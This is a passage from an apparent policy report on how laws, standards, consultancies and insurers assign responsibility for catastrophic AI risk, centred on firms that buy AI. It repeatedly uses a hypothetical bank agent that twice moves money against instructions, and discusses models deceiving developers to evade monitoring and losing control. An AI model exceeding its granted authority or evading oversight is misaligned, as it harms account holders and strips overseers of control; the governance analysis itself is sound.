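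The imaginary $2 billion company might pay to reduce an extreme risk if the same work also reduced an ordinary one. Suppose its AI agents make mistakes that cost it $1 million a year, and the same agents are the source of its 1 in 10,000 chance of disaster. For $400,000 a year, engineers could put hard limits on what the agents can do, which would halve both risks. Halving the risk of disaster is worth only $100,000 a year to the company, so it would never buy the limits for that reason alone. But the limits would also save it $500,000 a year on ordinary mistakes, which more than covers their cost. They would also reduce the expected harm to the public by $5 million.

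A cheaper control may deal with the ordinary mistakes just as well. For example, accuracy tests and staff training might also halve them for $100,000 a year but do nothing about the disaster.

| | Hard limits on agents | Accuracy tests and training |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly cost | $400,000 | $100,000 |
| Company's savings on ordinary mistakes | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| Company's savings on the disaster | $100,000 | $0 |
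| Company's net gain | $200,000 | $400,000 |
| Reduction in expected public harm | $5 million | $0 |

On these numbers, the company would choose the tests and training, and the entry in its risk register would look much the same either way. Translating an extreme risk into an ordinary one therefore works best when the control that prevents the extreme harm is also the cheapest way to prevent the ordinary one. Otherwise, somebody has to insist on the more expensive control and explain why the cheaper one isn't enough.

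### What evidence would tell useful translation from dilution

The most direct evidence would be a risk register's old entries. A researcher with access to them could check whether the first and current descriptions of a concern refer to the same event. If "agent disables its monitoring" has become "agent produces inconsistent output", the company has diluted the concern, however much it now spends on it.

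The next thing to look for is a test that the control could fail. Staff could run a copy of the agent on an isolated system, arrange for it to ignore an order to stop, and time how long they take to cut off its access. They would need to set the acceptable time beforehand and record the result. Meyer and Rowan argue that decoupled programs avoid collecting such results, so a missing test record suggests decoupling. A failed test is more informative if the company then delayed a launch or paid for repairs, because that suggests the results affected its decisions.

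In the companies Wright and Nyberg studied, climate work seemed secure until profits fell or a new chief executive arrived. A researcher could also follow the same entries through a round of cost cuts to see which controls kept their staff and money. If the cuts fell mainly on controls with no everyday benefit, that would suggest the company had been paying only to reduce the ordinary risk.

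## Whom do laws and standards make responsible for catastrophic AI risk?

Laws on catastrophic AI risk put nearly all of their duties on the companies that build frontier models. Companies that only buy AI have almost no legal duties here, and the few they have come from rules about other kinds of harm. Voluntary standards also apply to buyers, but they either mention catastrophic harm briefly or let each company decide what counts as severe. This evidence is directly about catastrophic risk, but it shows what companies are supposed to do, which may differ greatly from what they actually do.

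### Catastrophic harm in the NIST and ISO standards

NIST, the US standards agency, wrote its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) for any organisation that designs, develops, deploys or uses AI. While NIST was drafting it, *Actionable Guidance for High-Consequence AI Risk Management* (Barrett, Hendrycks and colleagues, 2022) proposed extra guidance on AI events with catastrophic consequences for society. The final framework addresses such events most directly in part of one sentence, under which companies should safely halt the development and use of any AI system that presents "catastrophic risks" until they have those risks under control.

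Taken literally, this rule is demanding, because a bank or a retailer would have to stop using a dangerous system. But the framework is voluntary, and NIST doesn't define catastrophic risk or set a limit on how much risk a company may accept. A company that doesn't look for catastrophic risks won't find a reason to stop. NIST does warn that being unable to measure a risk doesn't make it low, which is a useful reply to anyone who gives an unmeasured risk the lowest score.

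NIST's companion document on generative AI, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), is more specific. It lists 12 risks, including easier access to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and easier cyberattacks. Most of the others are familiar, such as made-up answers, leaked personal data and copyright. Neither misalignment nor loss of control is on the list. NIST limited the list to risks for which there was already evidence, and left out "speculative risks that may potentially arise in more advanced, future [generative AI] systems".

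Leaving loss of control off the list was defensible in a guide to the tools of July 2024. But compliance teams tend to use such lists as templates, and a team that copies this one will leave out loss of control too. NIST said that future updates might add risks.

NIST has not yet published a new edition of its main framework, but its web page *AI Risk Management Framework* states that version 1.0 "is being revised". In July 2025 the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion, according to NIST's *AI RMF 1.0*. Catastrophic risk is not on that list. In April 2026 NIST published a concept note for guidance on AI in critical infrastructure. That guidance could matter more than the revision, because the companies that run power grids and water systems are deployers whose failures could hurt many people.

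The main international standard is ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023. It describes how an organisation should manage its AI, and auditors can certify companies against it. Companies that follow it have to assess how their AI systems could affect individuals, groups and society, and these assessments can cover mass harm if someone thinks to include it. But *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) points out that ISO/IEC 42001 and its companion on risk, ISO/IEC 23894, mainly address narrow AI systems and largely predate frontier models. A certificate therefore shows that a company has a management process, but gives little indication of whether anyone there has considered the risk of losing control of an AI agent.

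ISO's standards also differ on how they define risk. As Ziosi and colleagues explain, ISO 31000, the general risk management standard, defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, which for a company usually means its own objectives. ISO/IEC Guide 51, a guide for writers of safety standards, defines risk as the probability and severity of harm to people. Under the first definition, a risk manager can properly rate a disaster by its effect on the company's objectives.

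### The Hiroshima questionnaire since May 2026

In 2023 the G7 countries agreed a code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI. The OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries, runs a questionnaire in which companies describe how they follow the code. The first round began in February 2025 and produced 25 reports, according to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*. The original form, *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct*, opened with a question about how a company defines different types of risk, "such as unreasonable risks".

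The *Hiroshima AI Process Voluntary Reporting Framework V2.0* (OECD, 2026), launched on 28 May 2026, distinguishes between model developers, application developers and deployers, and marks the questions meant for each.

Deployers that take part now have to consider how they decide when a severe risk becomes "unreasonable", though a company without formal thresholds may describe its decision process instead. They also have to consider whether they can interrupt an AI agent partway through a series of actions or revoke the authority they have given it. No other document discussed here has questions for AI buyers that come as close to addressing loss of control.

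The form is weaker on warning others. The OECD recommends that deployers explain how they use other organisations' incident reports, but it recommends the question about sharing such reports only for developers "and others where relevant". In several cybersecurity questions, companies can also tick a box labelled "These responsibilities are delegated contractually to model or infrastructure providers". This gives them an easy way to pass a concern on, although ticking the box makes the transfer public.

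Saeri and colleagues note that the scheme is voluntary and that nobody verifies companies' answers. More than 50 organisations had pledged to complete the new form when it came out. Most, including Microsoft, OpenAI and Mistral AI, sell technology. The fashion retailer Zalando and the Paris transport operator RATP are among the few known mainly for something else, and no major bank is on the list.

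### "High-risk" and "systemic risk" in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act uses two similar-sounding terms with very different meanings. The first, "high-risk", describes what a company uses AI for. The areas Fry lists include critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement and border control, so even simple software that filters CVs can be high-risk. The provider must run a risk management system and show that the product meets the Act's requirements before selling it. The deployer must assign people to oversee the product, and must also monitor how it works and report serious incidents, such as a death or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure.

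The EU AI Act defines "systemic risk" as a risk specific to the most capable general-purpose models that has a significant effect on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The harm must also be able to spread widely through the companies that use the model. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if training it took more than 10^25 computing operations. It sets no threshold for deaths or losses.

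The provider of such a model must test it, assess and reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office and protect the model from theft. The EU's voluntary code of practice for these providers names four systemic risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. European law therefore covers the risks that most company documents leave out, but it places the systemic-risk duties on the model's provider, and a company that uses the same model to draft emails has none.

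The two sets of duties also start at different times. Those on systemic risk have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. Models on sale before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The duties on high-risk uses were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed them, as The National Law Review reported that month. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI inside regulated products such as medical devices.

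### What California counts as a catastrophe

California's law on frontier AI, known as SB 53, has been in force since January 2026 and contains the most exact definition. Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, in a single incident. The model must also have done one of the following:

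- given expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carried out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evaded the control of its developer or user

This threshold is far lower than the million deaths or $100 billion in losses that MIT FutureTech used in its expert survey. An event that is catastrophic under the law could be an ordinary industrial disaster to people who worry about human extinction. The lower threshold seems sensible for a law, because regulators can learn from an incident with 60 victims, and a warning that came only after a million would be useless.

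The duties fall on "frontier developers", meaning developers that have trained a model using more than 10^26 operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a frontier safety framework and follow it. When they release a new model, they must publish a summary of their catastrophic-risk assessments. About every three months, they must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of the risks from using their models inside the company.

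All frontier developers must report a "critical safety incident" to that office within 15 days of discovering it, and warn an appropriate authority within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. Such incidents include injuries caused by theft of a model or loss of control over it, harm from what the law defines as a catastrophe, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring. The fine for a violation is at most $1 million, which is 0.2% of revenue for a company that just meets the $500 million threshold.

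California's law defines "deploy" as making a model available to somebody else. When a bank uses a supplier's frontier model internally, the supplier is the deployer under this law, although the bank would usually be called the deployer. A bank that adjusts a purchased model with its own data doesn't become a frontier developer either, unless it uses an enormous amount of computing power itself.

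### New York, Illinois and Congress

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Legislators amended it to match California's law more closely, and both now use a $500 million revenue threshold for large developers, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The amendments also cut the maximum fines by nine tenths, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for any later one. Developers have 72 hours to report an incident, much less than in California. The law does not regulate deployers or ordinary users as a separate class, according to JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight*.

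Illinois followed in July 2026 with a law modelled on the other two, according to *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (Dougherty, 2026). *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, finds that all three states' laws have the same main elements: transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

There was still no comprehensive federal law in September 2026. All three states let a developer meet some of its duties by following substantially equivalent federal standards, according to Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026). A bipartisan draft bill from two House members also focuses on developers. Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* reports that it would make large developers address and disclose "catastrophic" risks, and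 would bar state laws "targeting the development of AI models" for three years. Under that wording, states might still be free to regulate how companies use AI, so deployers could become the main group left for states to regulate.

### Which duties reach a company that only buys AI

The hypothetical bank bought its AI agent ready-made and has trained no model of its own. The agent twice found a way to release money from accounts it was told to leave alone. Suppose the bank does business in California, New York, Illinois and the EU.

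| Law or standard | Does it bind the bank? | What it asks of the bank on catastrophic risk |
|---|---|---|
| NIST framework | No | Stop using a system where catastrophic risks are present |
| NIST generative AI profile | No | Consider weapons, cyberattacks and weak supplier checks |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Only if the bank wants a certificate | Assess effects on society |
| Hiroshima questionnaire 2.0 | No | Describe thresholds for severe risk and limits on agents |
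| EU rules on high-risk uses | Probably not for this agent | Nothing specific; oversight and incident reports for high-risk uses |
| EU rules on systemic risk | No | Nothing |
| California, New York and Illinois laws | No | Nothing |

The EU AI Act treats scoring people's credit as a high-risk use but exempts the detection of financial fraud, so an agent that checks payments held by a fraud filter probably does not count as high-risk. From December 2027 the bank will therefore have legal duties under these rules for the software that scores loan applicants but not for the agent, which can move money out of thousands of accounts. A compliance officer who plans next year's work by legal deadline will spend it on the loan software. If the bank had built the agent itself, it would be the agent's provider under EU law, but the supplier would still be responsible for the model.

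The agent could in theory cause a catastrophe as California's SB 53 defines one. If it moved more than $1 billion against the bank's instructions in a single incident, that would count as a frontier model evading its user's control. The supplier would then have to report the incident within 15 days of discovering it. The bank would almost certainly know first, but the law doesn't require it to tell the supplier or the state.

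The agent's two unauthorised releases are not critical safety incidents, because they injured nobody and came nowhere near $1 billion. Tricking the bank's staff would not have changed this, since the law's clause on deception covers only a model that deceives its developer. The payments clerk could still write to the Office of Emergency Services, because members of the public may report incidents too, but officials must review developers' reports and only "may" review hers. The law's special whistleblower protections wouldn't help her either, since they cover certain staff of frontier developers.

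The bank can read its supplier's published framework and summaries, which give it more information than was public before. It can't read the incident reports, because they are exempt from California's public records law. From January 2027 the state will publish a yearly summary of incidents, but it won't identify the companies involved.

Other rules do apply to the bank. Singapore's new guidelines, for example, hold financial firms accountable for AI that a third party built. They cover the services a firm delivers, so they may well lead the bank to control the agent, but they don't call for it to consider mass harm.

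### Why it makes sense to concentrate on developers

Only the developer can retrain a model, test it with its safeguards removed or withdraw it from every customer at once. BSA, a trade association for software companies, argued in 2023 that deployers generally have no control over the developer's design decisions. BSA has an interest in how legislators divide these duties, but it is right on this point. For example, a bank made responsible for a model's virology capabilities could only ask the supplier about them.

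Ordinary customers also play no part in many of the worst scenarios. A terrorist might use the model through his own account, a government might steal it, or it might escape from the developer's computers before any customer has used it. No policy at a bank or a retailer would make much difference in these cases.

If 10,000 companies each spent $50,000 a year assessing the catastrophic risk of the AI they buy, the total cost would be $500 million a year, mostly for asking the same few developers the same questions. As with employment law, the paperwork could also come to count as compliance. California's legislators said they wanted to track the most advanced systems while "avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier".

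A duty shared by thousands of companies can also weaken accountability. After an accident, the developer could blame its customers for misusing the model, and they could blame the developer for selling it. If only a handful of companies are responsible, a regulator at least knows which ones to contact.

### What only a deployer can see or decide

BSA also argues that a developer generally has no control over how other companies later use its system. NIST similarly says that developers often don't know how customers will use a system, and that deployers may not realise their own use creates risks the developer never considered. *Ten Insights From Other Domains That Inform Responsible AI Frameworks* (Allison-Hope, Kelley and colleagues, 2025), written mostly by people who worked at Google, gives the example of AI in financial services. The developer knows more about how the system learned and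 works, while the financial firm knows more about its inputs and outputs.

This division matters a great deal for an AI agent because the supplier determines how likely the agent is to disobey, while the bank decides how many accounts a disobedient agent could reach. The bank's staff are also the first to notice when something is wrong.

It may seem that one customer's precautions are too small to affect a catastrophe. But companies that run the same model can all fail together. NIST's generative AI profile calls this an "algorithmic monoculture", and it is the half of the clerk's message that one bank can't deal with alone. Imagine that 200 banks use the same agent, that a fault appears in all of them at once, and that staff take an hour to cut off its access. If each bank loses $20 million in that hour, the total is $4 billion, four times California's threshold, although no single bank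 has come close to it. If each bank had capped releases at $2 million an hour, the total would be at most $400 million. The caps would work even if the developer had no idea that the fault existed. (Whether 200 simultaneous failures count as "a single incident" under California law is unclear.)

The experts surveyed by MIT FutureTech also gave deployers a substantial share of responsibility for misalignment and dangerous capabilities, though less than developers. Their ratings are only a rough guide, but they fit poorly with laws that place many duties on developers and none on deployers. Surprisingly, the experts rated deployers as more responsible for dangerous capabilities than for misalignment, although a deployer has less control over the knowledge in a model than over what an agent is allowed to access.

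Allison-Hope and colleagues compare the problem to climate change, where a company that sells a coal mine cuts its own emissions without helping the climate. Similarly, a bank that writes "see supplier contract" next to a risk in its register hasn't reduced that risk unless the supplier can prevent the harm.

How much deployers should do depends on how the harm would happen. The case for concentrating on developers is very strong for weapons design and stolen models. It is much weaker for agents that exceed their authority, because the customer grants that authority and can easily limit it. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), from a China-based international organisation, proposes dividing responsibility according to "actual control over models, interfaces, permissions and applications". By that test, developers should answer for what a model can do,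 and deployers for what they let it do. Present laws on catastrophic risk cover developers' share of this responsibility fairly well but almost entirely leave out deployers' share.

### What deployers could do, and whether anyone asks them to

Deployers can help most by limiting an agent's authority, as the bank would by capping hourly payments. NIST mentions being able to shut down or modify a system that behaves unexpectedly as a practical approach to safety, and the OECD's tick-boxes include interrupting an agent and limiting what it can do. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, has also proposed controls. All of these are voluntary. The EU's requirement for human oversight will be binding, but only for high-risk uses, which probably don't include the bank's use of its agent.

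Reporting near misses would take deployers little effort and could help everyone who uses the same model. If each of the 200 banks saw the agent get round a restriction twice and reported it, the developer could have 400 examples to study, whereas each bank alone would have two odd events in a log. EU deployers will have to report serious incidents in high-risk uses, but not near misses. The World Internet Conference assessed 24 countries and found that fewer than 30% had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

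Banks have reasons to keep quiet, since a report could alarm customers or help someone sue. A confidential reporting channel would reduce that problem. New York may be a good place to try one because the office in charge of its frontier AI law is part of the Department of Financial Services, which also supervises banks.

Deployers can also use their purchasing power. None of these laws or standards directs buyers to ask about catastrophic risk, although NIST lists poor vetting of suppliers as a risk. A bank could require its supplier to promptly report any critical safety incident involving the model it uses, provide full logs of the agent's actions, and let it suspend the service without penalty. A single customer may have little leverage over a frontier developer, but an industry association could draft standard terms for all its members, which would also save each of them from writing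 its own questionnaire.

Such a questionnaire may carry legal weight, at least in California. SB 53 forbids frontier developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage it, and the ban isn't limited to published documents. A supplier that gives a misleading answer to a bank's written question about loss of control could therefore be fined, unless it answered reasonably and in good faith. The bank would need to ask questions whose answers can be shown to be false, such as "Has this model evaded a user's restrictions in your tests, and how often?", rather than "Do you take AI safety seriously?"

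Governments could also make deployers disclose more. According to Saeri and colleagues, the EU AI Act does not require companies to report on the AI risks they face or create. They recommend that companies report on a standard set of risks, plus others suited to their industry and their role in AI, and state which precautions address each one. They cite climate policy, where listed British companies cut their emissions by about 8% relative to European peers once they had to report them. A deployer could start by reporting simple facts about its agents, such as the most money one can move in an hour and how long staff took to shut it down in the last drill.

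## What do consultancies, insurance brokers and governance vendors tell their clients?

Consultancies and brokers mostly tell their clients to worry about ordinary failures of AI governance, such as a system nobody is responsible for or output nobody checks. Some also mention loss of control or threats to human life, but their advice then turns to what the client could lose. Publications by the consultancy KPMG and the insurance broker WTW address catastrophic risk directly, while the material on assurance and insurance is mostly relevant by analogy. All these firms are selling something, so their publications are good evidence of what clients hear but not of how well companies manage AI.

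### Eighteen risks in KPMG's guide

KPMG's *Deploying trustworthy AI* (2026) is a guide for compliance departments, security teams, privacy offices, lawyers and internal auditors, the people who usually run a responsible AI program. It sorts 18 categories of risk under ten "pillars".

| Pillar | Risk categories, shortened |
|---|---|
| Accountability | Performance erodes over time; staff bypass AI risk management; nobody owns a tool throughout its life; weak accountability in the organisation |
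| Transparency | People can't tell AI content from human content; lack of openness about AI and data use |
| Explainability | Explainability missing from the design; lack of meaningful human review or intervention |
| Data integrity | Unreliable data |
| Reliability | Poor support and maintenance; poor understanding of how the AI is built |
| Security | Weak AI security; unsafe prompts |
| Safety | Inadequate response to safety threats from AI; "Threat to Humans" |
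| Privacy | Privacy violations |
| Sustainability | Wasted energy and electronic waste |
| Fairness | Harmful bias |

Of the extreme risks, this list covers mass misuse most clearly. Under "Threat to Humans", KPMG warns that people may misuse AI to threaten human life, with adverse effects on society. That wording could cover both a weapon that kills a million people and a scam that drives one victim to suicide. A company that buys AI for its call centre will probably think of something closer to the scam.

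KPMG's list of risks covers loss of control only in part. KPMG wants people to be able to override AI decisions, which it files under explainability, and wants companies to respond quickly to safety threats from AI systems. The hypothetical bank could satisfy that wording with either an override button inside its agent's own software or a switch in the payment system. If the agent ignored an order to stop, it could ignore the button too, but the switch would work. KPMG published the list without the controls that go with it, so clients have to spot this difference themselves or pay the firm to tailor the guide. A client in a hurry could easily end up with a diluted control like the button.

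KPMG either dropped misalignment from its 18 categories or never included it. The closest entry is a warning that AI may "drift from organisational strategy and intended objectives", which KPMG attributes to nobody owning the tool throughout its life. Appointing an owner is sensible, but it does not by itself correct misalignment. None of the categories covers an agent that takes unauthorised actions, either. This gap is more serious for deployers, because they could guard against such actions without using the word "misalignment".

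KPMG says its list is incomplete and expects readers to combine it with their existing procedures for security, privacy and suppliers. The guide describes its safety pillar in the same words as its security pillar: "safeguard AI solutions against bad actors, misinformation, or adverse events". This looks like a copying mistake, but read literally, it defines safety as protecting the AI.

### How WTW gets from extinction to governance

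WTW discusses extreme risk much more openly. *Beyond p(doom)* (Galy, Daffron and Stanbrough, 2026) explains to boards and risk managers why they should look past "p(doom)", AI researchers' shorthand for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe.

They argue that P(doom) is useless for managing risk because it combines very different scenarios into one figure, often without a shared time frame. In their view, the scenarios are kinds of failure that companies already face, and most AI losses will come from common weaknesses, such as trusting a model's output too much, expanding its use too fast or letting human oversight erode. They conclude that boards should ask how everyday failures add up rather than how likely a catastrophe is, and that each kind of failure should lead to a clear action with a specific leader in charge of it.

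Galy and colleagues list six kinds of failure:

- loss of control or misaligned AI
- capabilities that grow faster than oversight
- harmful human use, including cyberattacks and biological misuse
- social collapse, for example through economic shocks or failing infrastructure
- accidents in high-stakes systems
- conflicts or coordination failures between AI systems

This list of extreme risks is better than those most companies publish. The entry on misalignment even mentions "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals might all seek the same means, such as more resources or protection from being switched off.

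The criticism of p(doom) is also largely fair. A board can't tell from an estimate of 10% what it should do, and the number may combine risks as different as a bioweapon next year and an AI takeover in 2060. Limiting what an AI agent can do is useful whether the figure is 1% or 50%.

The claim that companies already face these failures is only partly true. An agent that exceeds its permissions at a bank is a small-scale loss of control, and learning to stop it is good practice for stopping a larger one, but a typical client has no small-scale biological misuse to practise on.

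The step about where losses come from is the weakest, because it confuses the number of failures with the size of the losses. Suppose that 1,000 ordinary AI failures a year cost $1 million each, or $1 billion in all, and there is also a 2% chance each year of a disaster costing $100 billion. The disaster adds an expected $2 billion a year, which is two thirds of the total expected loss, even though nearly every failure is ordinary. In 49 years out of 50, the loss records would show only ordinary failures, a pattern insurance brokers know well from hurricanes.

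If a board never asks how likely a disaster is, it also has no reason to pay for hard limits on its agents, because cheaper accuracy tests prevent the same ordinary mistakes.

Galy and colleagues suggest five questions for boards, which are narrower than their list of failures. The questions are where the company relies too heavily on particular models or suppliers, which combinations of AI risks could exceed its risk appetite, which strategic assumptions could fail, whether insights about AI lead to changes in controls, and how today's investment affects future resilience. The question about suppliers is good because it would lead the hypothetical bank to think about other banks running the same model. But all five are about the company's own prospects, and none is about what its AI could do to other people or how quickly staff could stop it. Elsewhere, Galy and colleagues do call on leaders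 to ensure they can detect problems and intervene early.

Under the four-outcome test, WTW keeps the name of the harm and insists that it have an owner. Whether loss of control is translated or diluted depends on what the client does next, and the board questions make dilution more likely. WTW names biological misuse but says little more about it.

WTW researchers Stanbrough, Fidlow and colleagues (2025) wrote in *AI in focus* that most organisations believe they are managing AI because it is on their risk register. They doubted that this belief was justified.

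WTW had borrowed from the debate about extinction before. Its *Artificial intelligence and pensions* (2024) used "FOOM", slang for sudden runaway growth in an AI system's abilities, to describe a failure in pensions advice. In WTW's version, an AI adviser pursues one objective without recognising that others matter, or gives pension trustees recommendations too complicated to check. The article compared this to the "paperclip problem", a thought experiment in which an AI system told to make paperclips turns everything it can reach into paperclips. This is quite a good small-scale account of misalignment, and trustees could test for these failures, but it leaves out the runaway growth that "FOOM" refers to.

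### What an AI assurance report would cover

Besides advice, the big accounting firms sell assurance. They examine a client's AI controls and report on whether the controls work. These reports could provide evidence to distinguish working controls from those that exist only on paper.

Deloitte (2026) announced an expanded range of such services in August. It sells AI risk assessments, model testing, help for internal auditors and redesigned controls, particularly where AI affects financial reporting. The announcement cites Deloitte's own finding that 74% of companies plan to deploy AI agents within two years while only 21% have a mature way of governing them. It promises governance that "enables innovation instead of blocking it" and doesn't mention mass harm or loss of control. *Leaders must move from caution to control* (2026), from WTW's broking business Willis, makes a similar pitch about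 adoption outpacing governance.

An assurance team could test whether staff can stop an agent that isn't following instructions, but the client normally decides what the team examines. KPMG describes its service as testing a company's processes, controls and claims about responsible AI. If the hypothetical bank's only control is a yearly accuracy test, a clean report would show only that the bank ran the test properly.

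The strategy consultancy BCG also starts from its clients' own losses. It warns that insurers may be carrying AI risks they can't see, as reported in Intelligent Insurer's *Insurers risk ‘silent AI’ without exposure visibility*.

### An exception among actuaries

*Introduction to AI extinction risk* (2024), a set of slides from the Institute and Faculty of Actuaries, a professional body, is much more direct. It covers whether AI will lead to human extinction, and sorts the possible answers by who causes the outcome and whether they intend it. For example, an AI dictatorship might wipe people out, or people might ask an AI system for something self-defeating. The routes to survival include solving the alignment problem and limiting research.

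The slides also reproduce the forecasting site Metaculus's estimates of the risk of existential catastrophe, which are the sort of number that WTW advises boards to set aside. The estimate is 60% if artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks) arrives between 2025 and 2029, 30% if it arrives in the 2030s and 6% if it arrives between 2060 and 2099. These are a crowd's guesses about something that has never happened, and they deserve little confidence. But splitting them by date answers one of WTW's objections to p(doom), and the pattern of higher risk with earlier arrival could matter for planning even if every figure is too high.

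This is only a partial counterexample, because the actuaries were educating one another rather than advising a client. It does show that people who price risks can discuss extinction in their own professional language. The slides describe the harm clearly, but they don't include a control for companies to use or identify who at a company would be responsible for the risk.

### Are fairness tools a stepping stone?

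Some people inside the governance industry have wanted it to do more about extreme risk. In the early 2020s, an employee of Credo AI, which sells AI governance software, said they had come to AI governance because of existential risk but found that most companies and policymakers were thinking about ethical issues such as fairness. In the employee's account, some cared for moral reasons, but more often for financial ones, since companies don't want news stories saying their AI is unfair. Credo AI itself was not specifically trying to reduce existential risk.

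The employee still thought the work could help. Fairness was the first goal other than performance that many companies set for their AI, and a company that learned to build in one such goal might later build in others. Software central to the development process could also support safeguards that customers hadn't asked for. The employee acknowledged that this argument depends on AI improving gradually enough for companies to learn.

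Later evidence supports the first half of this argument. Many companies now have intake forms, committees and monitoring that could also handle more extreme concerns. The interest in autonomous or unintended actions recorded in the latest AI Index and McKinsey survey is at least a move beyond a focus on fairness.

There is much less evidence that addressing discrimination leads companies to address misalignment. Many of the companies MIT FutureTech studied acknowledged discrimination, but none without its own general-purpose model acknowledged misalignment. KPMG's guide has an entry for bias but none for misalignment. The interviews with ethics staff suggest a possible reason. Fairness won support when it coincided with product quality or a legal duty, so companies may have learned to satisfy customers and regulators rather than to adopt new values.

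None of this refutes the argument, because a few years is a short time and the forms and committees do exist. A good test would be whether companies that bought fairness software early now check their agents for disobedience more often than similar companies that didn't.

### Advisers that also sell AI

KPMG announced a global alliance with Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, in May 2026. KPMG is giving all 276,000 of its staff access to Claude and building it into the platform they use for client work, according to *Big Four consulting has 2 AI nightmares* (Lichtenberg, 2026). KPMG also became Anthropic's preferred consulting partner for private equity, helping investment firms deploy AI in the companies they own. The deal is not exclusive, and KPMG's alliances with Microsoft and Google continue. PwC announced its own Claude deal in the same week.

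These firms have a clear conflict of interest. A consultancy that earns money from deploying AI earns less if it tells a client to wait. In its August announcement, Deloitte offers both workshops where clients explore prototypes and services for controlling the results. KPMG's guide ends with a note that its audit clients may not be allowed to buy some of its services. Such restrictions are meant to keep audits independent, but they don't stop other clients from buying both an AI system and advice on its risks from the same firm.

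A conflict of interest doesn't prove that the advice changed. KPMG published its guide two months before it announced the alliance, and WTW, which had no part in either Claude deal, also steered its clients away from p(doom). A consultancy also wouldn't need to keep quiet about extinction to please Anthropic. *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* (Franzen, 2026), an opinion piece that plays down the danger, reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance of AI causing human extinction within a decade at more than 10%.

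Client demand is a simpler explanation. In a WTW survey covered by Insurance Times, 38% of senior decision-makers listed failing to adopt AI strategically among their main AI worries. A firm whose clients fear being left behind will sell them governance that speeds up adoption, with or without an alliance. A change in the advice would be better evidence of bias, such as the next edition of KPMG's guide removing a control that made Claude harder to sell. Researchers could also compare how often firms with and without such alliances advise clients against deploying a system.

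### How insurers treat losses that arrive together

Insurers have a stronger reason than consultancies to think about very large losses, because they have to pay for them. Suppose an insurer has 10,000 clients, each with a 1% chance a year of losing $1 million through an AI failure. If the failures are independent, about 100 clients claim each year, and the total is almost always between $70 million and $130 million. A premium of a little over $10,000 per client covers that. If instead all the clients use the same model and a single fault hits them all at once, the average loss is still $100 million a year, but it comes from a 1% chance each year of losing $10 billion, which would ruin most insurers.

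WTW's research arm calls this systemic risk and considers it the hardest kind of AI risk for insurers, according to Risk & Insurance's *AI Liability Is No Longer a Future Problem for Risk Managers* (2026). *Switching AI providers does not make clients' risks independent* (Rosanes, 2026) covers research in which the insurer Zurich and the University of St. Gallen warn that AI losses can spread even when companies use different providers.

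For years most policies didn't mention AI, so they covered AI losses by default, an arrangement lawyers call "silent AI". In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard policy wording for US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. The broadest one, according to *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026), removes cover for injury and damage "arising out of" generative AI from general liability policies, the basic cover for harm a business does to others. It would apply to harm of any scale, from one customer's burnt hand to mass deaths caused by a chatbot's advice on weapons.

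Nobody yet knows how widely insurers will use these exclusions. *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) reports that more insurers are asking state regulators for permission to use them, but that their effect will become clear only as policies come up for renewal. *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) reports that most insurers' policies still did not mention AI in September. By November, *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) described exclusions spreading through both general and professional liability policies. The professional policies matter more to the hypothetical bank because its agent would lose money rather than injure anyone.

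Cyber insurers are also asking whether an autonomous AI system counts as an attacker under their policies and who is liable for what it does, according to BNN Bloomberg's *As AI agents go rogue, cyber insurers are adapting their policies* (2026). In *How rogue AI could trigger liability disputes for brokers*, Hughes (2026) describes an agent going rogue in insurance broking as a largely theoretical scenario. Both articles treat loss of control as a question of who pays, which is a reasonable question for an insurer, but answering it doesn't make an agent easier to stop.

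The broker Marsh opposes broad AI exclusions in insurance policies. *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says* (Saini, 2026) quotes its chief executive, John Doyle, as saying they could create "real confusion and uncertainty". Marsh earns money by arranging cover, so it has an interest in insurers continuing to offer it. Nick Studer, who runs Marsh's risk business, divides AI risks into new forms of familiar dangers and risks that expose gaps in existing policies. He was open to the possibility of a third category, "totally unique to AI", but was not certain that it exists. Loss of control would be an obvious candidate for this third category.

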